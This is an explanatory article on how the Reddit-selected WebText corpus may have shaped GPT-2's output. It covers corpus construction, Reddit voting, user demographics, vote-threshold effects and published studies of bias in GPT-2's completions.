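# Representational bias in language models trained on Reddit-derived text

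## How a training corpus can give a model a worldview

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large collection of writing, called a corpus, by adjusting it until its predictions follow the patterns in that writing. In February 2019 OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, announced a language model named GPT-2. Its corpus, WebText, held the text of about 8 million web pages that OpenAI selected through Reddit, a discussion website. A page could be included if a Reddit user had linked to it in a post that received at least three more votes for it than against it.

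Representational bias is a mismatch between the people or language a dataset is assumed to represent and those it contains. For example, Reddit's users are not a representative sample of any country's population, and the pages they share don't represent writing in general. Whether this mismatch affects a model's output is a separate question, because there are several steps between a vote on Reddit and a model's answer, and each needs its own evidence.

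### Predicting the next word

If most pages in the corpus complete the sentence "The best way to travel to work is by" with "car", the model will too. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training as roughly a cycle of guessing, checking and updating. The program takes the opening words, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and compares that guess with the token that comes next. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the right token gets a slightly higher probability next time.

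The usual penalty for a guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Suppose that 100 pages contain the sentence about work, and that 70 continue with "car", 20 with "bus" and 10 with "bicycle". A model that splits its probability 70/20/10 pays an average penalty of 0.80. Equal thirds would cost 1.10, and a model that put 90% on "car" and 5% on each of the others would pay 0.97. No split does better than 70/20/10, so training pushes the model towards the corpus's own proportions. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a car really is the best way to travel, or whether those hundred writers resemble commuters in general. (In practice a model rarely meets one sentence a hundred times. It pools what it has learned from many similar sentences, which makes the match looser.)

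The output also depends on how the program chooses words from these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the same question may get different answers on different occasions because a sentence can have several plausible endings. If 70% of the pages use "car" and 10% use "bicycle", a program that draws words in proportion to their probability will write "bicycle" about one time in ten, while one that always takes the most likely word will write "car" every time.

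This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model such as GPT-2. In post-training, the developer then trains the base model further on example answers and on human or automated preferences between answers, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. OpenAI says post-training aims to align the model with human values and preferences and to make it useful, effective and safe. A base model's output therefore reflects its corpus fairly directly, while an assistant's answers also reflect the developer's later choices.

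### Reddit and its votes

Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each have a topic or a format, such as r/politics or r/explainlikeimfive. Any user can start one. The founder appoints moderators, who can delete content, ban users and set rules, according to the glossary in Pew Research Center's 2016 study *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*. Users post their own text, links to other websites or both, and other users comment underneath.

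Users also upvote posts and comments they think deserve to be seen and downvote those they think do not, and these votes drive what the site displays. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. Reddit calls these scores karma. It also uses the word for a user's running total, which follows the votes only approximately, according to Reddit help text quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained*.

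A Reddit link's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so it doesn't show how many people voted or how divided they were. A link with three upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as a link with 503 upvotes and 500 downvotes. The score also doesn't show why people voted. A reader may upvote an article because it is accurate, because it is funny or because it supports their side.

### Representational bias, historical bias and representational harm

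An unrepresentative corpus can shift a model's answer even when nobody has written anything false or hostile. In the commuting example, suppose half of a country's workers live in cities, and "car" and "train" are the only possible completions. If 90% of workers outside the cities and 30% of those in them would write "car", text that matched the country would have "car" in 60% of cases. If city-dwellers wrote four-fifths of the corpus, that share would fall to 42% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%), and "train" would become the most likely completion.

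The shift of 18 percentage points is the product of two gaps. City-dwellers' share of the corpus is 30 points higher than their share of the country's population, and they favour "car" 60 points less than other people do. If either gap were zero, there would be no shift. A corpus can therefore be badly unrepresentative of people without causing any distortion on subjects that the groups write about in the same way. This is one reason why Reddit's demographics alone are not enough to draw any conclusion about a model.

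*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) describes representational bias as the gap between the true distribution of something and the part of it that exists in digital form. In one of its examples, Gestapo officers burned their organisation's records at the end of the Second World War, so those records can't be included in any later collection. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the similar term "representation bias" for a slightly different problem, in which a dataset has too few examples of some group for a model to work well on it. It cites ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Programs trained on ImageNet recognised categories such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from Pakistan or India. By this definition,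 even a faithful sample can fail a group that makes up 5% of the population, because 5% of the data may be too little to learn from.

Historical bias would remain even if the training data were a perfect sample. Suresh and Guttag describe it as arising when an accurate record of the world leads a model to produce results that people do not want. In 2018, for example, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would accurately reflect those companies, but whether it should is a question of values. Google changed its results to show more women. Adding the missing writers to a corpus reduces representational bias, but resampling does not remove historical bias, because the record was already accurate.

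Historical bias and sampling bias are hard to tell apart from a model's output alone. A model that nearly always makes its chief executives men may reflect real inequality, an unrepresentative corpus, or both, and only comparing the corpus with an outside figure can show which. If 5% of chief executives in 2018 were women, a corpus from that year with the same share would be accurate and the bias would be historical, but a corpus with a share of 1% would add a distortion of its own.

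Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or erases a group of people. Suresh and Guttag take the term from Solon Barocas and colleagues, who contrast it with allocative harm, in which a group loses an opportunity or a resource. If a search engine shows advertisements about criminal records mainly beside African American names, the stereotype is a representational harm. If a lender then turns those people down, that is an allocative harm. The city-dwellers' corpus has representational bias but causes no representational harm, while a perfectly representative sample of a prejudiced society's writing could cause that harm without having the bias.

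A corpus's representational bias depends on what people take it to represent. WebText has little bias as a record of pages that Reddit's voters approved of, but a great deal as a sample of English. Jo and Gebru infer that OpenAI assembled it to improve performance across many language tasks, and so sought a variety of contexts without paying particular attention to the variety of people. To model American English comprehensively, they propose also collecting language from groups who seldom write online, taking class, education, age and immigration status into account.

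### From Reddit's users to a reader's screen

Jo and Gebru state the common inference, in a parenthesis, that a model trained on Reddit data reflects Reddit's users. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) divide how people's views reach the training data into stages: who takes part in online forums, who stays, what a collector gathers and what the filters leave. They argue that current practice favours the dominant viewpoint at every stage. Extending the sequence to the person who reads a model's answer gives seven stages.

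| Link | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Who uses Reddit | Population surveys from the years when users posted the links, with separate figures for those who post and vote |
| What they link to | Counts of linked sites and subjects, set against what other people read and write |
| What gets upvoted | A comparison of links above and below the cut-off, by subject and opinion |
| What the corpus keeps | A record of every removal step and of the text it removed |
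| What the model learns | Models that differ only in their corpus, given the same prompts |
| What post-training changes | One model, tested before and after |
| What the user reads | Answers to ordinary users' questions, under the product's real settings |

Surveys document who uses Reddit well, at least for the United States. Pew Research Center found that 4% of American adults used Reddit in 2016, and that they were younger, more often male and more often liberal than the public. Among users who got news there, 71% were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 47% called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of all adults. Bender and colleagues quote 67% men and 64% under 30, and apply those numbers to Reddit users as a whole. Pew reweighted its survey in an updated edition in May 2016. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew survey of 5,022 adults, found that 26%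 used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, though Pew changed its survey methods in between. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats are still more likely than others to use the site. So are college graduates, about 40% of whom use it, compared with 15% of people with no more than a high school diploma. The 2016 figures are the better guide for GPT-2, because its corpus predates 2019.

Reddit users who write more have more influence on a training corpus. Pew examined three months of comments that named a presidential candidate and found that six in ten of the nearly 100,000 commenters wrote only one, while a quarter wrote three or more. A survey of users counts each person once, even though the busiest appear many times in a corpus built from their activity, and no national survey describes that minority.

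The second link is weaker still, because the people who choose a page are mostly not the people who wrote it. In Pew's sample of discussions, 62% of the posts linked to another website, and a quarter of those links led to image or video hosts. The rest could lead to newspapers or to blogs by people who have never used Reddit. A young, male readership may affect which of a newspaper's articles enter a corpus without making them sound as if young men wrote them. The bias would probably appear first in the choice of subjects. Of the ten subreddits with the most comments in those months, two were about video games and two about sport, and the main news forum came ninth.

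Bender and colleagues explain how voting and filtering can leave some groups' writing out of a corpus. Older people in Britain and the United States have used blogs to argue against ageism, but few other sites link to these blogs, so collectors who follow links tend to miss them. Filters that delete every page containing a word from a blocklist can remove forums that gay and transgender people built for themselves. These cases give good reason to expect a loss, but they do not measure it. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI used a program trained to pick out web pages that resembled text from GPT-2's corpus, Wikipedia and a collection of books. This filter reportedly removed unintelligible pages well, but Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what else it removed.

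The mechanism also does not determine the direction of the bias. Bender and colleagues expect racist and misogynistic views to be more common in web text than in the population, while Pew's survey found that Reddit's audience leaned liberal. Both can be true of Reddit, since a liberal-leaning readership can share the site with hostile communities. But they lead to different predictions about a model, and only testing the model can show which prediction is correct.

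If GPT-2 writes like a young American man, the cause could be Reddit or the internet as a whole, which over-represents young people and residents of rich countries. To isolate the effect of Reddit's users and votes, a researcher has to compare the model with one trained on web text selected another way. Post-training can also weaken or reverse a base model's tendency or add a new one, and researchers can't tell which from an assistant's answers alone.

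### Default views and reproducible ones

A model's worldview is a measurable pattern in its output: the opinions it expresses, the traits and roles it associates with groups of people, and the subjects it turns to when a prompt leaves the choice open. Using the term does not imply that the model believes anything. Bender and colleagues would deny that it can. They argue that models learn only the form of language, without access to meaning, and that readers supply the coherence because they are used to finding beliefs and intentions behind a text. The pattern can be measured whether or not they are right. If a model gives "train" a probability of 58%, that figure does not depend on whether the model understands trains.

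The same model still gives "car" a probability of 42%, and a different prompt can raise that figure because the probabilities depend on all the words before the blank. After "I live twenty miles from the nearest station, and the best way to travel to work is by", the relevant patterns come from people in that position, and "car" becomes the most likely ending. A model can therefore reproduce many viewpoints that it seldom offers unprompted. Its default view is the one it produces when the prompt contains no cue about who is speaking or to whom.

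Arguments about bias often confuse the views a model can express with the views it expresses by default. A model that can write a persuasive speech for any party may still lean one way when asked a plain question, and most people who ask plain questions do not specify whose perspective they want. Conversely, a model with a lopsided default may still be able to express other views, though it may express some of them poorly. If a group wrote little of the corpus, a model asked to speak as a member of that group has to draw on what outsiders wrote about it, and the result may be closer to a stereotype than to anything the group would say.

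Measuring a model's default takes some care because every prompt contains cues. The language of the question, a British spelling or the word "commute" can each be a cue. Researchers therefore have to ask the same question in many wordings and look at the probabilities of all the answers, because the most likely answer alone would make a 58% lean look like a certainty.

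## WebText: how GPT-2's corpus was made and whose choices it records

OpenAI built WebText to give GPT-2 readable text on as many subjects as possible. Most earlier language models had learned from one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia articles or novels. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced GPT-2 in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, suspected that this narrow training was a major reason AI systems coped badly with unfamiliar material. They wanted text that happened to contain examples of many tasks. For instance, an English article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it demonstrates translation, and a model that learns to predict such articles may learn to translate.

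The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages many times larger than the language modelling datasets of the time. But Trinh and Le, who used it in 2018, reported that many of its documents were mostly unintelligible, and OpenAI had the same problem in its early experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results by keeping only the documents that most resembled the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford and colleagues could not do the same because they did not want to assume which tasks GPT-2 would perform. Paying people to sort through the whole web would have cost too much.

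Reddit's users had already done some of that sorting for free. OpenAI took the pages they had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, treating that score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes the resulting corpus as more diverse in content than earlier datasets and higher in quality than Common Crawl. Radford and colleagues did not test the claim about quality by training the same model on both WebText and Common Crawl. Diverse content also does not show that the people who chose it were diverse, because a fairly narrow group can choose pages on a wide range of subjects.

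### From 45 million links to 8 million documents

OpenAI started with 45 million links and ended with slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. That is about 18 documents for every 100 links, and the average document is about 5,000 characters long, or two to three book pages. OpenAI didn't publish how many links it lost at each step.

In its model card for GPT-2, a short public description of the model and its data, OpenAI says that it used a blocklist to avoid subreddits with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content, but it does not name them. Because the blocklist screened subreddits rather than individual pages, a page shared in a blocked subreddit could still enter WebText if somebody else had posted it elsewhere. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive text in language models and their corpora, WebText did include some pages that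 hostile communities had shared.

OpenAI then combined two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to separate the main text of each page from the menus, advertisements and code around it. Links to pictures and videos have little or no text to extract, which must account for some of the losses. Newspaper's developers built it for news articles, so it probably extracts text from those better than from shop listings or discussion threads. If so, the software gave news a small advantage regardless of how Reddit users voted.

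The next step was to remove duplicates, so pages with more karma got no extra weight. A page that 50,000 people upvoted appears once in WebText, just like a page with the minimum score of 3. A popular subject can still make up a large share of the corpus, because many outlets write about it and each article counts separately.

OpenAI also removed pages that were not in English. When Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over the remaining text, they found only 10 megabytes of French, or about 0.025% of the corpus. Other machine translation researchers were using about 500 times as much. GPT-2 could still translate some French into English. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, while the best system trained without example translations scored 33.5. Even a very small amount of a language in the corpus can therefore give a model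 some ability in it. OpenAI, not Reddit, chose to filter by language, so a French page could enter the corpus only if the filter missed it, however many votes it had received.

Finally, OpenAI removed every Wikipedia page, because researchers make many of their tests from Wikipedia and a model that has already read the test passages gets an inflated score. WebText is therefore an incomplete record even of what Reddit's voters approved of, since it leaves out Wikipedia however often they linked to it.

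All the results in the GPT-2 paper come from a preliminary version of WebText with no links created after December 2017. OpenAI never released the whole corpus, but it did publish 250,000 documents that it had held back for testing, about 3% of the total. For most other purposes, outside researchers use OpenWebText, a reconstruction by Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University. They applied the same karma rule but devised their own cleaning process, since OpenAI hadn't explained its process in detail. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the five-word sequences in each document, and dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents, according to the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later and larger corpus of the same type.

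WebText and OpenWebText are almost the same size but share surprisingly little text. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that at least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29%, also appear in OpenWebText. It describes the two corpora as covering different but overlapping periods, whereas the documentation for OpenWebText2 lists both as ending in December 2017. In either case, different cleaning rules would explain part of the difference, as would pages that changed or vanished before Gokaslan and Cohen could download them. Findings about OpenWebText are good evidence of what OpenAI's method tends to produce, but weaker evidence of exactly what GPT-2 was trained on.

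People often post the same link several times, and Radford and colleagues do not explain whether a single post had to reach 3 karma or whether the scores could add up. *OpenWebText2*, built by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses the combined score. Under that rule, a page that three people posted with a score of 1 each is included, though it would be excluded if a single post had to reach 3.

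### Readers chose the pages, and other people wrote them

WebText contains the pages that Reddit users linked to, and OpenAI's model card says that none of the data comes directly from Reddit. If a user posts a BBC article about Brexit under a sarcastic title and 400 people argue about it in the comments, only the article can enter the corpus, so GPT-2 learns to predict the journalist's prose rather than what the Reddit users wrote.

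In their acknowledgements, Radford and colleagues thank the many millions of people who wrote the text, shared the links or upvoted them. The sharers and voters influenced which subjects and outlets were included, while the writers and their editors determined the wording, the tone and which facts to mention.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, describe some of the biases that come from the writers. They cite a 2018 survey of American newsrooms in which racial minorities made up 17% of staff and 13% of leaders, compared with 37% of the country's population. They also expect formal writing to dominate the corpus, because news organisations follow style guides. Any corpus with a lot of news in it would have both biases, even if a representative panel of readers, rather than Reddit users, had picked the articles.

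The distinction between selecting documents and writing them weakens a common criticism of WebText but does not refute it. *RealToxicityPrompts* argues that a karma threshold biases whose language and perspectives a model learns, and cites the fact that Reddit's users are mostly men. That is evidence about who selected the documents. To show that men also wrote most of them, researchers would have to identify who wrote each document in a large sample.

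### News sites and the long tail

Gururangan and colleagues found that the documents in OpenWebText came from 311,000 domains (addresses such as nytimes.com), and that 1% of these domains supplied 75% of the documents. Those roughly 3,100 domains contributed an average of about 1,900 documents each, while the other 308,000 averaged six or seven.

| Domain | Documents in OpenWebText | Share of all documents |
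|---|---|---|
| bbc.co.uk | 116,000 | 1.50% |
| theguardian.com | 115,000 | 1.50% |
| washingtonpost.com | 89,000 | 1.20% |
| nytimes.com | 88,000 | 1.10% |
| reuters.com | 79,000 | 1.10% |
| huffingtonpost.com | 72,000 | 0.96% |
| cnn.com | 70,000 | 0.93% |
| cbc.ca | 67,000 | 0.89% |
| dailymail.co.uk | 58,000 | 0.77% |
| go.com | 48,000 | 0.63% |

All ten carry news, mostly from British and American organisations. (CBC is Canada's public broadcaster, and Disney uses go.com for ABC News and the sports channel ESPN.) Together, the ten sites supply only about 11% of the documents, so the table doesn't establish Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the corpus. The researchers also found many blogs, sports sites and technology sites among the most common sources, and they would need to classify the other 89% of the documents to know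 whether news is a majority.

OpenAI's own list of the most common domains in WebText is quite different from OpenWebText's. The top four in the model card are Google, Archive (a web archive), Blogspot (a blogging service) and GitHub (a code-sharing site). The rest of the top fifteen includes six news organisations that are also among OpenWebText's ten leading domains: the BBC, CNN, the *Guardian*, the Huffington Post, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The other five are Yahoo, eBay, Wikia, WordPress and Pastebin.

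Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but there are several likely reasons. The two lists appear to group addresses differently. OpenAI's appears to merge everything under a company's name, so that thousands of separate blogs count as Blogspot, while the OpenWebText table lists bbc.co.uk by itself, although the BBC also publishes at bbc.com. OpenWebText also excludes documents shorter than 128 tokens, which would remove many Google Maps links and eBay listings. OpenAI may have counted links before it finished cleaning, in which case sites with little prose would rank higher in its list than in the text GPT-2 was trained on. The two corpora also share less than a third of their documents. The OpenWebText count is probably the better guide to the prose GPT-2 learned from, because it covers documents that survived the cleaning.

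A high score on Reddit didn't guarantee accuracy. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared the news sites with an independent set of ratings and found that at least 272,000 of the documents shared by both corpora came from sites with low or mixed factual reliability.

OpenAI lists Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings* among the topics that WebText covers heavily. GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time when prompted on these topics, but it could do badly on highly technical or obscure ones. An uneven choice of pages can therefore affect how well a model writes about a subject, as well as which opinions it expresses.

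Reddit's interests also changed while the links were accumulating. Pew Research Center counted comments about the American presidential candidates in May, June and September 2015. About 165,000 mentioned Bernie Sanders, more than the counts for Hillary Clinton (85,000) and Donald Trump (73,000) combined. The forum for Sanders's campaign received over 200,000 comments in those months, while only 212 of the comments that named a candidate came from a forum devoted to Trump. Yet *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that at least 40,000 documents in WebText had also appeared on r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters. Inferring the corpus's politics from Reddit in the summer of 2015 would therefore have missed that community almost completely.

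### Who used Reddit while the links accumulated

Pew Research Center first surveyed Reddit's users separately in spring 2013 and found that 6% of online American adults used the site. Among those aged 18 to 29, 15% of men and 5% of women used it, as did 8% of men aged 30 to 49. Pew interviewed 2,252 adults by telephone, so its sample can't have included many more than 135 Reddit users. The threefold gap between young men and young women is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages are rough.

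Pew's 2016 survey is closer to the end of the period WebText covers, and language model researchers cite it most often. It gives separate figures for all Reddit users and for those who got news there, and the two sets are easy to mix up.

| Pew's 2016 survey | All Reddit users | Users who got news on Reddit | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 71% | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 64% | 59% | 22% |
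| Liberal | 43% (probably) | 47% | 24% |

The figures for news users and for all adults come from Pew Research Center, and the 67% and 64% from Bender and colleagues. TechJunkie, a technology website, draws the same distinction for men. Gururangan and colleagues give the news users' figures for sex and age as if they described all Reddit users. Their political figures, 43% liberal and 19% conservative, presumably do describe all users, because they don't match Pew's for news users, 13% of whom were conservative. The mistake is small, since by either set of figures about two-thirds or more of the users were men and about three-fifths were under 30.

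The number of users is less certain. When Pew reweighted the survey in May 2016, its estimate of Reddit's share of American adults fell from 7% to 4%. Pew ran another survey in the summer of 2018, a few months after the last links in WebText, and Axios (2018) reported that Reddit still had by far the most male audience of the platforms studied. Reddit had become much more mainstream by 2025, when Gottfried and Park put the share of adults using it at 26%, but this was six years after GPT-2 was finished.

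All of these surveys cover only adults in the United States. Poynter (2016) quoted Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian as saying that the site had 230 million visitors a month, more than 110 million of them from the United States, so slightly more than half came from other countries. Pew's figures also leave out anyone under 18. Chang, Patel and Razi (2026), in *Adolescence to Adulthood Online*, cite an industry estimate that people aged 13 to 24 now make up about 35% of monthly users. They also collected over 440,000 posts from 2010 to 2023 by people who had given their age as 24 or younger, which confirms that young people were posting during WebText's period.

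Visitor counts and surveys also measure different things. Four per cent of American adults in 2016 was about 10 million people, less than a tenth of the 110 million American visitors Ohanian counted. Many of those visitors probably followed a search result to a single discussion and wouldn't have told a pollster that they used Reddit. Someone who visited on both a phone and a laptop may also have been counted twice.

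### The people who vote

Voting on Reddit requires an account, which most visitors do not use. Fortune (2016) reported more than 200 million visitors a month but only about 4 million logged-in users on a typical day. The pool of possible voters on any day was clearly much smaller than the readership, although comparing a daily count with a monthly one exaggerates the gap. Many people who log in also don't vote on a given post. No survey has measured the age, sex or politics of those who vote.

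There is better evidence about how Reddit users vote. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Maria Glenski and colleagues recorded everything 309 of them did on the site for a year. Of the posts they voted on, they rated 73% without first opening the content. This small group may not be typical. If other users behave similarly, though, an upvote is often a judgement on a headline, and 3 karma is weak evidence that anybody found the article itself interesting or educational.

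Luck also affects which links become popular. Eric Gilbert, in *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit* (2013), found that users overlooked 52% of the links that later became most popular when they were first posted. The pages were the same each time, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the time of day, the title or who happened to be looking. Many pages that fell short of 3 karma were presumably no worse than those that reached it.

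### How a threshold can enlarge a majority

A vote threshold can make a majority's share of the corpus larger than its share of the voters. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose that 70% of Reddit's voters belong to group A and 30% to group B, that the links they post split the same way, and that people upvote only the pages their own group likes. If a page that everyone liked would get five upvotes on average, a page for group A gets 3.5 (5 × 0.7) and a page for group B gets 1.5 (5 × 0.3). If voters act independently, the number of upvotes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a page with an average of *m* gets fewer than three is e<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

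Group A gets 68% of its pages to the threshold, and group B gets 19%. Out of 1,000 links, group A posts 700 and gets about 475 into the corpus, while group B posts 300 and gets in about 57. The corpus therefore splits 89:11, even though the voters split 70:30 and nobody cast a downvote.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Change to the example | Group A's pages that pass | Group B's pages that pass | Split of the corpus |
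|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 19% | 89:11 |
| One vote is enough | 97% | 78% | 74:26 |
| Five votes are necessary | 27% | 2% | 97:3 |
| The poster's own vote counts as one of the three | 86% | 44% | 82:18 |
| People post each page twice, and either post can qualify | 90% | 35% | 86:14 |
| People upvote the other group's pages half as often as their own | 80% | 63% | 75:25 |
| Ten times as many votes | almost 100% | almost 100% | 70:30 |

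The fourth row is closer to the real site, because Reddit automatically gives each new post its author's upvote. The last row shows that a threshold of 3 makes little difference on a busy forum, where nearly everything that either group likes will pass. The distortion arises on quieter forums, where a page depends on two or three people happening to see it. A smaller community is at a disadvantage there even if its members are just as enthusiastic. Downvotes could make this worse. For example, a page with five upvotes from group B and three downvotes from group A has a score of 2 and is left out of the corpus.

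Although about 67% of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men, the 89:11 ratio is not an estimate of how male WebText is. Men and women like many of the same articles, so the row in which people also upvote the other group's pages is more realistic for them, though that row uses an arbitrary figure. The example also concerns whose preferences a page satisfies, not who wrote it.

### Why reweighting is difficult

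Pollsters deal with an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented people. In principle, a developer could do the same with a corpus. To restore a 70:30 split in the example, each of group B's documents would have to count about 3.6 times as much as each of group A's. The developer could do this by showing the model group B's documents more often.

The developer would first have to know which documents belong to group B. Pollsters can ask people their age and sex, but Reddit shows a post's score but not who voted, and its users mostly go by pseudonyms. The people who wrote the linked pages are no easier to classify. Many news articles have a byline, but a name is an unreliable guide to a person's sex and little help in working out their age, class or politics. *RealToxicityPrompts* examined a copy of WebText that had no web addresses, so its researchers could trace a document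 to a subreddit only if they also found it in OpenWebText.

The subreddit where a link was posted might roughly indicate who voted for it. Nurses probably helped choose a page that came from r/nursing, for example. But links to the most common news sites tend to appear in large general forums such as r/news and r/worldnews, which attract people of every kind, so the forum's name reveals almost nothing about who voted.

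A developer also has to choose which population the weights should match. Matching the 70-to-30 split among voters in the example would only reproduce Reddit. The developer could instead aim for the population of the United States, everyone who writes English, or the people who will use the model, and each target calls for different weights.

Even with perfect labels, reweighting can't recover the 243 of group B's 300 posted pages that failed to reach the threshold. It can only give more weight to the 57 that passed. If those are unusual, for instance because they also appealed to some of group A, reweighting increases the share of the group's most widely liked writing but still leaves out the rest. Jo and Gebru's proposal to collect missing writing deliberately would avoid this, but it would cost much more.

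Some of the rejected pages can still be found. Public archives of Reddit include low-scoring posts, and EleutherAI planned a raw version of OpenWebText2 with every page it had downloaded and the Reddit data for each. A researcher could use such a collection to compare links just above the score threshold with those just below it, and measure how the threshold changed the mix of subjects and opinions without knowing who voted.

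## What GPT-2 wrote about people and places

GPT-2 is a base model, so it continues whatever text a user types. Researchers test it for bias by giving it the start of a sentence, changing a word that names a group, and comparing what follows. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows five completions of each of two such prompts on its *GPT-2* page. The completions of "The White man worked as a" include a bus conductor, a plumber and a journalist. Those of "The Black man worked as a" include a car salesman, a police sergeant and a slave. Five completions are too few to show how often GPT-2 writes such things, so the main studies collected hundreds or thousands.

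Skewed output could come from the Reddit users who chose the pages, the English-language web they chose from, or the society the pages describe. Comparisons with official statistics and with models trained on text selected without Reddit help to separate these causes, but only a search of the corpus can show what it contained.

### Crime, religion and respect

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 and studied the risks during that time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's tests of the two largest versions. The researchers collected at least 100 completions of each prompt, read them, and sorted them into categories such as male, female and genderless.

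GPT-2 usually described criminals as male. Its male victims suffered more shootings, beatings and stabbings, while its female victims suffered more sexual assault and domestic abuse. Solaiman and colleagues point out that American crime statistics show similar patterns; for example, men made up 73% of arrests in 2017. When prompted with "Police describe the suspect as", GPT-2 mostly described the suspect as white or Black. White people account for most arrests in the United States, but Black people are overrepresented, making up 27% of arrests and 13% of the population.

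These results seem to reflect American society, or at least how American newspapers report crime. "Police describe the suspect as" is a stock phrase in local crime reporting, so any English corpus with a lot of news would contain many examples. Arrest figures are also an imperfect benchmark, because they record whom the police arrest, and newspapers report only some of those cases.

Completions of "God is" were often Christian. Solaiman and colleagues suggest this is because Christianity is the dominant religion in English-speaking countries and so much biblical text is online. Both reasons would apply to nearly any English corpus. Other completions mentioned Nietzsche, Locke, or the video games *World of Warcraft* and *Dota*. Video games were among the most active subjects on Reddit, so the game references may reflect its users' interests, but Solaiman and colleagues do not report how often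 the games appear in WebText.

When the prompt was a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day, GPT-2 mostly continued in English or in a mixture of English and meaningless characters, largely because OpenAI had removed pages that were less than half English from the training data. The largest version wrote Bangla characters more often than the smaller one, though seldom real words. This was the only test in which the two sizes differed significantly.

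Solaiman and colleagues compared the completions with national statistics but not with WebText, although OpenAI had the whole corpus. Their explanations are reasonable guesses about what WebText contained.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, measured "regard", their term for how a completion would make most readers think of the person it describes. Regard differs from sentiment, the overall tone of a sentence. Their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ. They wrote ten phrases, five about respect (such as "was known for") and five about work (such as "worked as"), and began each with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" and "the straight person" in turn. The smallest GPT-2 produced 500 completions for each group on each topic, or 6,000 in total.

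A program then classified the regard in each completion. It had learned from only 212 hand-labelled examples and got just under four-fifths of its 30 test examples right, so a small difference between two groups could be due to its mistakes.

GPT-2 produced more negative completions about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people, in sentences about both respect and work. Completions about men were more negative than those about women when the topic was respect, but the reverse was true for work, where "prostitute" was a frequent completion for women. If the only cause were hostility to women among Reddit's users, or web writers in general, the completions about women should have been more negative on both topics.

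Sheng and colleagues ran the same prompts on an older Google model, trained on about a billion words of news, and found less bias overall. WebText may therefore have added some bias that news alone would not have. But the two models have different designs, and WebText contains many blogs and other websites as well as news. The extra bias could come from that kind of writing, regardless of how it was collected. Sheng and colleagues did not search either corpus.

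### Jobs and the labour market

The most common jobs GPT-2 gave women were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, generated 396,000 completions with the smallest version of GPT-2 and compared many of them with American employment figures. About half of the prompts described a person, as in "The woman works as a" or "The Hindu man works as a". The others used common first names from around the world. Software extracted the job titles from the completions.

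Eight jobs made up half of GPT-2's completions for women, compared with 16 for men. Over 90% of the software engineers GPT-2 wrote about were men, and over 90% of the prostitutes were women. Only writers, reporters and sales representatives were split about evenly.

Kirk and colleagues matched 44 of the 50 jobs GPT-2 named most often to occupations in the US labour statistics for 2019. They had used equal numbers of prompts for each group, so they first rescaled the results to fit the make-up of the American workforce. For most jobs, the share of women in GPT-2's completions was close to the real share. Where it differed, it was usually closer to 50%. On average, GPT-2's figure was 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where fewer than 25% of workers were women, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where more than 75% were.

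GPT-2 did much worse at predicting how common each job is.

| | GPT-2 | United States, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are nurses | 11% | 4% |
| Women in the five most common jobs for women | 41% | 17% |
| Men in the five most common jobs for men | 24% | 14% |

(The paper's text gives 10% for the last figure, but the five jobs it lists add up to 14%.)

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a country has equal numbers of men and women, and 4% of the women and 0.4% of the men are nurses. Women then make up 91% of nurses. If a model raises the two figures to 11% and 1.1%, women still make up 91% of its nurses, even though it makes nursing almost three times as common as it really is.

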